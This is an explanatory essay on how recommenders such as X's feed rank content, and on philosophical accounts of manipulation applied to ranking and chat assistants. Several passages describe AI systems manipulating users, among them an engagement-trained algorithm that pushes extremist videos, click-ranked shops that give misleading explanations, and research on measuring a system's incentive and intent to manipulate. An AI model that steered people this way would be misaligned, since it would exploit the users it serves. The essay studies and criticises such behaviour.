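# Designing recommender and decision-support systems that show users their reasons and do not manipulate them

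## How a system picks a recommendation, and two kinds of reason for it

A recommender system is software that scores many items for a user and shows the highest-scoring ones. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and social networks to fill their feeds. Recommenders are one kind of decision-support system, which is software that advises a person who makes the final choice. Other kinds include a program that warns a doctor about a drug interaction and a chat assistant that someone asks which washing machine to buy.

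These systems affect what people choose even when they offer no argument. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, treat a recommendation as a nudge, the behavioural economists' word for a feature of a choice setting that steers people without forcing them. A short list hides the options it leaves out, and its order makes some options easier to notice than others. Designers cannot avoid this influence, because any display has to put the options in some order.

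Designers can affect how the system influences people. One proposal is for it to influence them by showing reasons that bear on their choice, such as why a phone would suit them and why it might not. This is appealing partly on ethical grounds, because influence that works without reasons may be manipulation. It also has a practical benefit, because people who can see a reason can notice if it is a bad one.

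### From predictions to a ranked list

X (formerly Twitter) is a good example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. In the pipeline X (2026) describes, the system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the network. To find posts from the rest of the network, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and a search picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by authors the user has blocked.

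A larger model, a transformer (the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots), takes the user's history and predicts how this user would react to each remaining post. It produces 15 probabilities per post. Among them are the probabilities that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, block its author or report it. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

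score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

It sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones.

The weights determine what the feed favours, and X added them to the public code in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, lists them. Opening a post has a weight of 0.4, a like 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. The negative weights are far larger in magnitude: −43.2 for pressing "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

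For example, suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it. Counting only those two actions, the post's score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. A second post has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17. The second post ranks higher, even though the user is less likely to like it, because they are more likely to reply to it. If there is also a 1 in 2,000 chance that the user reports the second post, its score drops by 234 × 0.0005 = 0.117 to 0.053, and the first post ranks higher.

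As Antipov explains, each weight multiplies the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not a count of other people's actions. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so a report needs a huge weight to affect the score. After the release, some readers took the weights to mean that a single report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them.

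After computing the weighted sum, the system makes further adjustments, so a post's place in the feed can depend on more than the user's predicted reaction. It cuts the score of an author's second post by half and the scores of later ones by up to three quarters. It cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 25%. A later step moves similar posts apart, and another lifts some posts by little-known authors to around 15th or 16th place. A separate module inserts advertisements.

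When X published its ranking algorithm, it withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Published weights also go out of date because platforms adjust them often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us* pointed out about an earlier release.

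A system's objective is the quantity it is built or trained to maximise. X's objective is predicted engagement, where engagement means observed behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, shares and return visits. Other recommenders work the same way but maximise a different quantity, such as the star rating a user would give a film or the chance of a purchase. Some operators include their own earnings in the objective. Jesse and Jannach point to price- and profit-aware recommenders, which balance value to the consumer against value to the company.

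None of these quantities is user welfare, meaning how well the user's life or choice goes for them. No system observes welfare directly, and engagement is a poor measure of it. In a study of 715 X users described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with users' stated values.

### Advice in clinics, in finance and in chat

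Unlike a feed, a clinical decision-support system usually deals with a few options and a trained user. It may estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or check a new prescription against a list of known interactions, and then a doctor decides. The doctor often knows things the software has no data on, such as how the patient looks this morning. The patient has to live with the decision, so the reasons that count are the patient's, even though the doctor reads them.

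An automated investment adviser typically asks clients about their goals, how long they can leave the money alone and how much loss they could bear, then matches their answers to a portfolio. The recommendation is openly based on the user's circumstances, which is a good start. But it may take twenty years to find out whether the advice was good, and a company can't wait that long to correct its formula.

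Chat assistants are unusual because they may not compute an explicit score. A large language model (LLM), a model trained on text that can write explanations and hold conversations, generates its answer piece by piece. The same process produces both the product it recommends and the reasons it gives. Those reasons can read well whether or not they influenced the choice. If the assistant draws its candidates from a shop's search results, the shop's ranking has narrowed the options before the model starts its answer.

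### The user's reason and the selection reason

When we say that one of these systems shows its reasons, "reason" can mean two different things, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

A user's reason is a fact that counts for or against an option for that user, whether or not any software has a record of it. For example, a phone's long battery life is a reason for a traveler to buy it, but hardly a reason for someone who works beside a charger.

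A selection reason is the fact about the system that made it rank an option where it did. On X, the selection reason for a post might be a high predicted chance of a reply, together with the boost for little-known authors. A user's reason can influence a score like X's only through the behaviour it leads to. If a user replies to a post because it is worth reading, its worth has some effect on the ranking, but an insult that drew the same reply would also affect the ranking.

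An explanation can give either kind of reason without the other. *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems* (Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues, 2015) discusses an explanation from MovieLens, a film recommender, that gives almost only selection reasons. It tells the user that the system examined 1,000 people, picked the 50 whose ratings best matched the user's, and based its prediction on the 33 of them who had rated the film. The user has to work out what this implies about the film, roughly that people with similar tastes liked it. Conversely, a shop can list a product's good points alongside a recommendation that it made for some other purpose.

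Most explanations that people see seem to mix the two kinds of reason. Jameson and colleagues analyse them as an argument plus what they call a fidelity claim. "This movie stars your favorite actress" is an argument, which the user can weigh like any other. "That's why this movie is being recommended" is the fidelity claim, which is about the system. Designers seldom need to state it, because users tend to infer it when an argument appears next to a recommendation.

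The fidelity claim matters because people use it to judge the adviser. A user who learns that the actress was the system's only reason for a recommendation may sensibly ignore it. If the actress had nothing to do with it, the user is judging a process that never took place. Jameson and colleagues conclude that if an argument does not reflect the system's processing, designers should present it as an argument, not an explanation. This seems right, though it requires some restraint from designers who are trying to sell something. Jameson and colleagues assume throughout that the aim is to help people make choices they will be satisfied with. They acknowledge that some designers would rather have their recommendations accepted, and so may want to make them look better founded than they are. They add that this kind of bias is easy to introduce, but do not explain how.

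The design goal is a system whose selection reasons are the user's reasons, and which shows those reasons to the user. If the system ranks by the user's reasons but doesn't show them, it may give good advice, but the user has to take it on trust. Showing the user's reasons while ranking by something else is a sales pitch, even if everything the system says is true.

### Three phones and one buyer

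A small example makes the gap visible. All of its numbers are invented. A shop can recommend phone A, B or C to a buyer who has said how much three features matter: battery 0.5, price 0.3 and camera 0.2. The shop scores each phone out of 10 on each feature, and a higher score for price means a cheaper phone. The fit of a phone to this buyer is the weighted sum

fit = 0.5 × battery + 0.3 × price + 0.2 × camera.

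For phone A, the total is 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.8 = 5.3. The shop also has each phone's profit margin and predicted click rate.

| Phone | Battery | Price | Camera | Fit to buyer | Predicted click rate | Margin | Clicks × margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5.3 | 0.12 | €60 | €7.20 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 5 | 7.6 | 0.08 | €30 | €2.40 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 0.07 | €20 | €1.40 |

A shop that ranks the phones by predicted clicks puts A first, with 1.5 times B's score. A shop that ranks by clicks times margin, a crude stand-in for expected profit, also puts A first, with 3 times B's score. A shop that ranks by fit puts B first, C second and A last. All three shops use the same data about the phones and differ only in their objective.

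Suppose the shop ranks by clicks, recommends A and adds the explanation "A has an excellent camera." This is true, and it gives the buyer a genuine reason to choose A, since the camera has some weight for this buyer. But the buyer cares most about the battery, and A's is the worst of the three. Compared with B, A gains 0.8 points of fit on the camera but loses 2.5 on the battery and 0.6 on the price. The shop also ranked A first because of its predicted click rate, not its camera.

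The camera may be what draws the clicks, but its quality is at most an indirect cause of the ranking, because the shop would still have put A first if a flattering photograph or a misleading headline had drawn them. A line that gave the selection reason would read "We put A first because we expect you to click on it", which is honest but gives buyers almost no help in choosing a phone. For the shop that ranks by clicks times margin, the line would have to mention the 60 euros. Buyers would probably find that informative, and shops may leave it out for that reason.

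The shop that ranks by fit can explain its recommendation much more easily. It can tell the buyer that B has the best battery of the three, which is what the buyer cares about most, but that its camera is only middling and C costs less. Each of those facts is a reason for or against B for this buyer, and each entered the score that put B first, so the shop doesn't have to invent a justification afterwards.

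The example is simpler than real life in at least two ways. It gives the shop a set of weights, but Jameson and colleagues observe that people often have no stable criteria when they start to choose and develop them along the way. A buyer who has never run out of battery on a long journey may not know to give battery life a weight of 0.5. The example also assumes that people choose by comparing features, which is only one of six patterns the chapter describes. People also go by past experience with a brand, by what their friends use, by a standing policy, by picturing the consequences, or by trying something and seeing how it goes. The table has no column for a reason like "My sister has the same phone and can help me set it up", though it is a good reason to buy a phone.

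To change a shop that recommends A into one that recommends B for the buyer's own reasons, a designer has to decide what counts as manipulation, choose an objective other than clicks, and keep the system from changing what the buyer wants. The designer then has to produce reasons for and against each phone, check that they are the real ones, and test whether buyers who see them choose better. All of this has to hold up even when a 60-euro margin gives the shop an incentive to abandon it, and it has to satisfy the law on what a system must explain.

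## Deciding what counts as manipulation

A shop that wants to stop manipulating its buyers needs a definition its engineers can use. Philosophers have proposed several, and they lead to different fixes. Suppose the shop ranks phones by predicted clicks but tells buyers it recommends phone A for its excellent camera. If manipulation is hidden influence, a label reading "ranked by predicted clicks" would solve the problem, and A would stay on top. If manipulation is trickery, the shop mainly has to make sure nobody there intends to mislead the buyer. If manipulation is influence chosen without regard to the buyer's reasons, the shop has to change how it picks phones.

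In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, since each reveals some cases and obscures others. He describes two standards for judging them. Under the narrow standard, a good definition covers every case of manipulation and nothing else. Under the broad standard, it also matters whether designers can apply the definition and what happens when they do. He leaves open how to trade accuracy against usefulness. Someone building a recommender needs both, because even an accurate definition is no help if nobody can check whether a system meets it.

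### Hidden influence

Perhaps the most influential account is Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). They hold that manipulators intentionally and covertly influence a person's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them.

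This account clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, because people who argue with us or threaten us do it openly. It also fits the way we feel tricked when we learn later that someone was steering us. It explains much of the unease about online platforms, which hold detailed records of people's weak points. Susser and his co-authors cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could work out from teenagers' activity when they felt stressed or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements.

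The account also divides nudges into two groups. A nutrition label is open and helps people think, so it isn't manipulative. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, though the benefit may justify it. A ranked list of phones looks more like the cafeteria example, since few buyers think about how the order affects them. The design requirement is therefore to disclose the influence and to stop exploiting users' weaknesses.

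Some manipulation happens in plain view. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She sees exactly what he is doing but still feels guilty and cancels the trip. In Klenk's own case, an online marketer notices more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. As an expert in targeting, she knows why she is getting them, but they still make her doubt her plans. Another example is the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and tiresome to cancel.

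In cases like the father's, Susser and colleagues suspect that the manipulator is usually trying to hide his strategy and failing, and they say that the attempt to hide it is what matters. But they also say that a manipulator succeeds only if the target stays unaware. Klenk takes them to require successful concealment, and objects that a sales trick would then stop counting as manipulation once the buyer saw through it. This would shift part of the burden onto victims, and governments might prefer educating the public to restraining companies. His objection is much weaker if an attempt is enough. The roach motel is a harder case for Susser and colleagues, because cancelling is just as tiresome for a customer who understands why, so the company has no need to hide anything.

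Disclosure may also have little effect in practice. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, cites research by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues in which telling people that an advertisement was personalised did not significantly change their decisions.

### Bypassed reasoning and intended tricks

Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses rational deliberation. For example, a charity might use a chatbot to write guilt-inducing appeals that work on readers' emotions and ignore the merits of the charity. But Klenk points out that people also accept testimony without deliberating. If a trusted friend says that a phone is reliable, most of us believe it, and the friend hasn't manipulated us. Relying on a familiar name can also be a rational shortcut. A shop that followed this definition strictly would have to remove star ratings and friends' recommendations,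 which often help customers. The definition may also miss some manipulation, since peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without seeming to bypass anyone's reasoning.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post by the philosophers behind the paper "Manipulative Machines", revises the idea of manipulation to cover software. Its example is an imagined Instagram engineer who builds an algorithm to suggest interesting videos and measures interest by viewing time. After training, the algorithm shows extremist propaganda to everyone, because people who hate it watch it for as long as people who like it. The engineer never intended this, so a definition that requires a human intention to manipulate would miss the case.

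Dropping intention altogether would make the definition too broad. The post gives the example of Daniel, three months sober, who sees a stranger resembling his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The sight bypasses his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. The post therefore counts an influence as manipulation only if it bypasses rational decision-making and is there partly because it tends to do so. The propaganda meets this condition because the algorithm shows it for its effect on viewers. The stranger's face does not, because it isn't there for its effect on Daniel.

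Robert Noggle, another philosopher, focuses on what the manipulator intends. According to Klenk, Noggle held that manipulators try to trick people into violating a norm of belief, desire or emotion. Noggle later changed this to an intention to induce a mistake, mainly to cover manipulation by pressure. A scammer who texts a parent while posing as their child is a clear case. This account requires that nobody design the system to mislead.

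Defining manipulation by intent is too weak because automated testing can produce tricks that nobody intended. A website owner can have software try out many page designs and install whichever sells the most. The winning page may pressure or confuse customers, even though the owner wanted only sales and never looked at how the page achieved them.

Some researchers respond by combining the definitions. Kenton and colleagues, writing about language models, count influence as manipulation if it bypasses rationality, tricks people or pressures them. This broad definition is attractive for safety, but Klenk objects that it repeats the false alarms of the definitions it combines. It also gives designers no single thing to fix, since a disclaimer that helps against hidden influence does nothing about pressure. Klenk also doubts that software could detect manipulation from wording alone. "You promised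 to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent reminder, depending on why the speaker says it.

### Four things to measure in an AI system

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four features that definitions of manipulation tend to use, without settling on one definition. They also give ways to measure each feature in software.

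| Feature | What to ask | A possible measurement | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Would influencing the user raise the system's reward during training? | Diagram the causes and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the user | It is often unclear what belongs in the diagram |
| Intent | Does the system act as if it were planning its effect on the user? | Change the circumstances and see whether it adapts to keep its influence | Researchers often can't inspect what the system predicts or values |
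| Covertness | Is the user unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | Ask users, or test how well they understand the system | Asking can prompt people to say yes, and even designers may not understand the system |
| Harm | Would the user have been better off without the system's action? | Estimate how the user would have changed without the system | People change anyway, often for the better |

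A system can have some of these features without the others. It may have an incentive to influence people but never act on it, perhaps because it had too little training data. A system with random settings could in principle behave manipulatively without any incentive. Carroll and colleagues still think incentives deserve attention, because they expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn, and designers can change those incentives.

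The list is a useful first check on the click-ranking shop. The shop's software has an incentive to influence buyers, most buyers don't know how it ranks phones, and some end up with a worse one. But none of the four features covers whether buyers see reasons. A shop could openly nag people into buying the phone that suits them without giving them reasons, and this would be neither covert nor harmful.

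### The indifference view

Klenk's own account fills this gap. He first set it out in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020), and has since refined it without changing its core. It has two conditions:

1. The influence has a goal, such as getting someone to do, believe or feel something.
2. The aim of revealing reasons to that person does not explain why the influencer chose this means of reaching the goal.

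The first condition excludes accidental influence, such as when a very tall person intimidates others just by standing there. The second concerns only the means of influence. A manipulator may know that the target has excellent reasons to go along, and may even care about those reasons, but does not care whether the chosen method shows them to the target. Roughly, on Klenk's account, the manipulator would have used the same method even if it hadn't shown the target why they should agree.

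Influence can be non-manipulative without a long argument. According to Klenk, telling someone to stop smoking because the experts agree that it causes cancer is not manipulative, since the speaker means to convey a reason. This matters for recommenders, which often have room for only a few words. A shop that lists a product first because it fits the buyer best, and says so, could count as giving honest testimony even if the buyer never studies the details.

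Klenk originally called manipulation "careless" influence, then switched to "indifferent" because many manipulators plan with great care. His blog post *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) explains the view in terms of function, so that it applies to software without assuming that software intends anything. A design's function here is the effect that explains why the design is as it is. The roach motel's function is to keep subscribers locked in, whatever any particular designer intended. The function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is to keep people watching, and it selects extremist videos regardless of whether they give viewers any reason to watch them.

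An engagement-ranked feed meets both conditions. The goal of X's ranking, for example, is engagement, and it selects posts for their predicted effect on behaviour, not to show users a reason to read them. On Klenk's account, the feed is therefore manipulative even if X is open about its method, users make no mistakes and nobody at the company wishes them ill.

How far the verdict extends to other commercial systems depends on how strictly one reads the second condition. In his 2020 paper, Klenk says that aiming to maximise a behaviour necessarily displaces the aim of revealing reasons. Christopher Burr objected that software might reveal reasons in order to win users' trust. Klenk accepts this, but answers that the software would still be unlikely to reveal reasons for their own sake. On this reading, a company that wants to make money would have little hope of building a system that doesn't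 manipulate its users.

By 2023, Klenk had tentatively suggested a milder version. The motive to reveal reasons need not be the only or main motive, but it must help cause the choice of means across a range of circumstances. A shop could want profit and still meet this requirement if it kept giving honest reasons even when another method would sell slightly more. This version seems better for design because it is still demanding, but businesses can meet it.

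### Failed explanations, lucky ones and good intentions

Suppose the shop that ranks by fit tells a buyer that phone B has a 5,000 mAh battery, and the buyer doesn't know what that means. The explanation has failed, but it isn't manipulation. On what Klenk calls the narrow reading, which he adopts, only the influencer's motives count, so a sincere attempt to reveal reasons passes even if it reveals nothing. A shop can therefore avoid manipulation by his definition and still be useless to its customers. But anyone who sincerely aims to reveal reasons has to consider what the particular person can understand. If the shop learns that buyers don't understand the figure and keeps printing it, its claim to be informing them becomes hard to believe.

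A message can still be manipulative if it only happens to give users a good reason. Klenk discusses Cronometer, a nutrition app whose emails tell new users that people who log an activity in their first week usually keep using the app. This gives users a reason to log something. But if the company chose the message only because it gets the most people to log, it didn't choose it in order to reveal reasons to them. The philosopher Moti Gorin similarly imagines a politician who gives voters sound arguments purely because sound arguments win votes.

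A shop might do the same by testing twenty sentences about phone B and keeping the one that sells best. If the winner is a true statement about the battery, the buyer has received a good reason, and calling this manipulation can seem pedantic. But the method is fragile, because a shop that cares only about sales will switch to "only two left!" if that sells better next month.

On this account, well-meant influence can still be manipulative. A school board manipulates pupils when it rearranges a cafeteria so that they eat better, and so does a mother who promises her son chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. Both want what is good for the child, but they choose a method that works without showing the child why. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) applies the same point to chatbots that promote healthier behaviour or better learning, since they may pursue these ends by manipulative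 means. Klenk also worries that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may lose some of their capacity for independent judgment.

Giving a system the goal of improving user welfare is therefore not enough to prevent manipulation. The designer also has to limit how the system may pursue that goal. Suppose the phone shop could measure user welfare perfectly and ranked its phones by it. If its software were free to use any method that raised welfare, it might put an invented countdown beside phone B or hide phone A on the third page. The buyer would get the right phone without knowing why it was right, and couldn't correct the shop if it had misjudged how much battery life matters to them.

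Klenk leaves open the separate question of whether benevolent manipulation is always wrong. For example, some people might willingly choose a health assistant that uses manipulative tactics because those tactics work, and he does not settle whether such trade-offs are legitimate.

### Can transparency manipulate?

If people can be manipulated with true statements, they can be manipulated with a true account of how an algorithm works. This possibility is central to a dispute about FICO, the credit score that over 90% of US lenders use. The categories of data behind the score are public, so borrowers can learn, for example, that paying bills on time helps.

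Wang, whose argument Klenk reconstructs, thinks that this openness leads borrowers to see FICO's standards as natural and objective, and to stop asking whether the scoring is arbitrary or unfair. Lenders profit from customers who have learned to be reliable, because they can charge them higher interest at a lower risk of default. Wang concludes that when lenders have more power than borrowers, transparency here exploits people's vulnerabilities and so can be manipulation. Ulrik Franke criticised the inference that transparency leads borrowers to stop questioning the standards. He also pointed out that following the standards can be in the borrower's interest, and that being able to do things without reflecting on them each time is valuable.

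Klenk accepts Wang's conclusion but rejects his argument. Klenk sees no reason to single out the tendency to follow norms as a vulnerability, since it is part of ordinary social life. If the scoring is unfair, the scoring itself is at fault, and borrowers would hardly be better off knowing nothing about it. Klenk's own argument doesn't depend on whether publishing the criteria makes people less critical, which is an empirical question.

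In his view, whether FICO manipulated people depends on why it chose its way of informing them. It did not if it wanted to help borrowers work out how to get a good score, but it did if it chose its words to make people think well of FICO, even if every word was true. He separates the decision to be transparent from the choice of how to do it. A company may decide out of conviction to make its algorithm transparent and then have to choose between a text and a video. Choosing the video because people learn more from it is fine, but choosing it to win favour with users is manipulative.

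The same goes for "Why am I seeing this?" panels on recommendations. A team that tests three accurate wordings and keeps the one that most increases trust is manipulating its users. Klenk also lists compliance with regulation among the motives that can make transparency manipulative. By his own distinction, though, a company can explain itself because the law requires it without manipulating users, as long as it chooses the wording for clarity.

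### Testing the phone shop

Klenk suggests a counterfactual test for detecting indifference, which compares what the system showed a user with what it would have shown that user in the same situation if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference between the two is a possible sign of manipulation.

The shop that ranks phones by clicks showed phone A to the buyer who cares most about the battery, and praised its camera. A shop that aimed to reveal reasons would have shown phone B, described its battery first and said that A has the better camera. Both the phone and the explanation differ, so the test points to manipulation.

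A photographer might give battery a weight of 0.1, price 0.1 and camera 0.8. For this buyer, A scores 8.1, B 5.6 and C 4.8. A shop that aimed to reveal reasons would recommend A for its excellent camera, and the click-ranking shop does the same. The test therefore finds no discrepancy, although on Klenk's account the click-ranking shop is manipulating this buyer too. Testers would need to compare outputs for many buyers, because a shop that shows A to all of them is unlikely to be responding to their reasons.

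The test can also wrongly flag honest mistakes as manipulation. If a sincere shop had the wrong battery data, or a buyer had misjudged their own priorities, the shop's recommendation would differ from the ideal one.

A more direct check is to change one thing at a time and watch the ranking. Suppose a better photograph raises B's predicted click rate from 0.08 to 0.15. The shop that ranks by predicted clicks now puts B first, though nothing about the phones or the buyer has changed. The shop that ranks by fit keeps its order. If A's battery score rose from 4 to 10, its fit for the first buyer would rise to 8.3, putting it above B in the fit ranking. In the click ranking, A would move only if the better battery also changed the predicted clicks.

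This is close to Klenk's 2021 question of whether the designers of Headspace, a meditation app, would have chosen its "Mindful Moments" notifications even if the notifications had not revealed any reasons to be mindful. He treats "no" as the sign of manipulation, but this looks like a slip. He defines a manipulator as someone who would have used the method anyway, so the sign should be "yes".

### Objections to the indifference view

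All of these tests depend on knowing what revealing reasons would look like. The phone example comes with a set of weights, but real buyers don't, and Klenk doesn't say how many reasons a system should show or how it should choose among them. He concedes that the ideal needs more detail, and hopes to find it in philosophical work on evidence and good deliberation. Without that detail, the view is more useful for ruling designs out than for choosing among good ones. It rules out an invented countdown, which reveals no reason to buy a phone on any reading, but it can't determine whether a buyer needs to hear about two drawbacks or five.

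Aims are also hard to observe, and people in a large company may have different ones. An engineer may want to inform users while a manager wants sales and a lawyer wants to avoid a fine. Klenk admits that he has no full answer to whose motives count. He proposes looking at which methods the company could have used, some more revealing than others, and which one it picked. The problem seems easier for software with an explicit objective than for people. Anyone can read the weights X has published, for example, but this approach doesn't work for a chat assistant that computes no explicit score.

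Training a model on people's labels of manipulative outputs won't remove the difficulty of deciding what counts as manipulation. Klenk notes that people have a questionable record of spotting it, and that their judgments sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions.

The most serious objection is that the view counts too much influence as manipulation. In 2020 Klenk himself argued that software may be unable to grasp reasons, because it works with correlations in behaviour, and behaviour alone doesn't show a person's reasons. If so, software could never aim to reveal reasons, and all its attempts to influence people would be manipulative. By 2024 he saw this as a risk for his view, since a definition that condemns all generative AI would not help distinguish legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

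On his reading in terms of function, a system need not grasp reasons to have the function of revealing them. A nutrition label grasps nothing, but it can still have the function of informing shoppers. A recommender could likewise have the function of revealing reasons if its designers select and test its outputs for how well they do so. The argument about grasping reasons then no longer shows that every system manipulates, though it still gives reason for concern about systems that learn only from clicks.

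Plenty of harmless behaviour might also count as manipulation. Klenk accepts that much selling does, because sellers often don't care whether buyers see their reasons. He uses dressing up for a job interview as an example of influence that isn't manipulation, but a candidate who wears a suit simply because it works seems to meet both of his conditions. One could answer that the suit shows the employer that the candidate is serious, but many applicants probably never think about it that way.

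Klenk replies that "manipulative" doesn't mean "wrong". This makes the wide definition easier to accept, but it also means that calling engagement-ranked feeds manipulative no longer shows that they should change. He claims only that choosing a manipulative method is a moral failing of some degree if a method that reveals reasons would be as effective and as safe. The phone shop would have no excuse for an invented countdown if a sentence about the battery sold phone B just as well. But if the countdown got more buyers to take the phone that suits them, the shop would have to decide how much it matters that buyers see the reasons.

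## Choosing what to optimise: clicks, stated wishes or welfare

The shop that ranks phones by fit has a reliable number for how well each phone suits the buyer, which real shops lack. Designers of a real recommender need an objective they can compute from recorded data, but nobody records welfare. They can instead count what people do, ask people what they want, or wait to see how a choice turns out.

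### Why engagement is the usual objective

Engagement data is plentiful and immediate, since every visit produces clicks and viewing times. Surveys yield far less data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the app of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questions. A million views therefore yield a million viewing times but at most about 100 survey answers.

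Ranking by engagement also keeps people coming back, which matters to a company that sells advertising. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the service and returned less often. In a 2020 test of this kind, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Predicted engagement may not explain the whole difference, since the ordinary feeds also used quality ratings and other signals. Platforms optimise engagement because it is best for business, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*.

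Short-term engagement can be a poor guide even for a company that cares only about its own growth. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, and a test that short can favour the option that is worse for the company in the long run. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality checks, such as those against clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered after three months and later exceeded that of the comparison group.

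The main problem, which longer tests don't remove, is that people can use something for years without valuing the time they spend on it.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how even a platform that only wants to make its users happy can misjudge what they want when it relies on their behaviour. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips and wants more or hopes someone will take the bowl away.

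In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. The user then goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. With probability p, an item tempts the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while it is interested. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of what they could have done elsewhere in that time.

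A session therefore has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may carry on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which simply costs W. Adding the two parts gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

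If the expected value is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

The term p/(1 − p) makes sessions longer but, when multiplied by W, reduces their value. The table below gives an example using the invented values v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Chance that an item tempts the impulsive self (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
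| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

As the platform makes its content more tempting, sessions grow from 5 items to 14 while their value to the user falls by 90%. Then the user quits, apparently without warning. Kleinberg and his colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, which measures how tempting the content is, the setting that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero value. In this example, that setting is p = 10/11, which produces sessions of 15 items.

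The platform can't detect this from session lengths. With p = 0 and q = 8/9, sessions also last 9 items on average, but they are worth 18 to the user instead of 6.

Engagement isn't always a bad guide, though. When the more tempting items are also the better ones, value can rise with p for a while before it falls. If nothing on a platform is very tempting and all its items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value.

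Engagement and value can also diverge when users are not giving in to temptation, because some content holds their interest for longer but gives them less per item. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. For a phone shop, this is probably a greater danger than temptation. A buyer who has to open nine product pages to find a phone with a decent battery produces many clicks because the shop is serving them badly.

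The model explains how engagement and value can diverge, but not how often they do. It also makes some strong assumptions, such as that the reflective self accurately predicts how much it will get out of a visit after accounting for the time it will waste.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's engagement ranking selected with what users said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated these tweets in random order for the emotions each expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They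 also rated political tweets for their leaning and their hostility towards the other side.

The researchers reported differences in units of standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is a small difference and 0.5 SD a medium one.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
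| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

The engagement ranking also left readers feeling more of all four emotions in the survey: happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three, reasoning that a platform wants its users in a good mood so that they return. This was the only one of their five hypotheses that the data didn't support.

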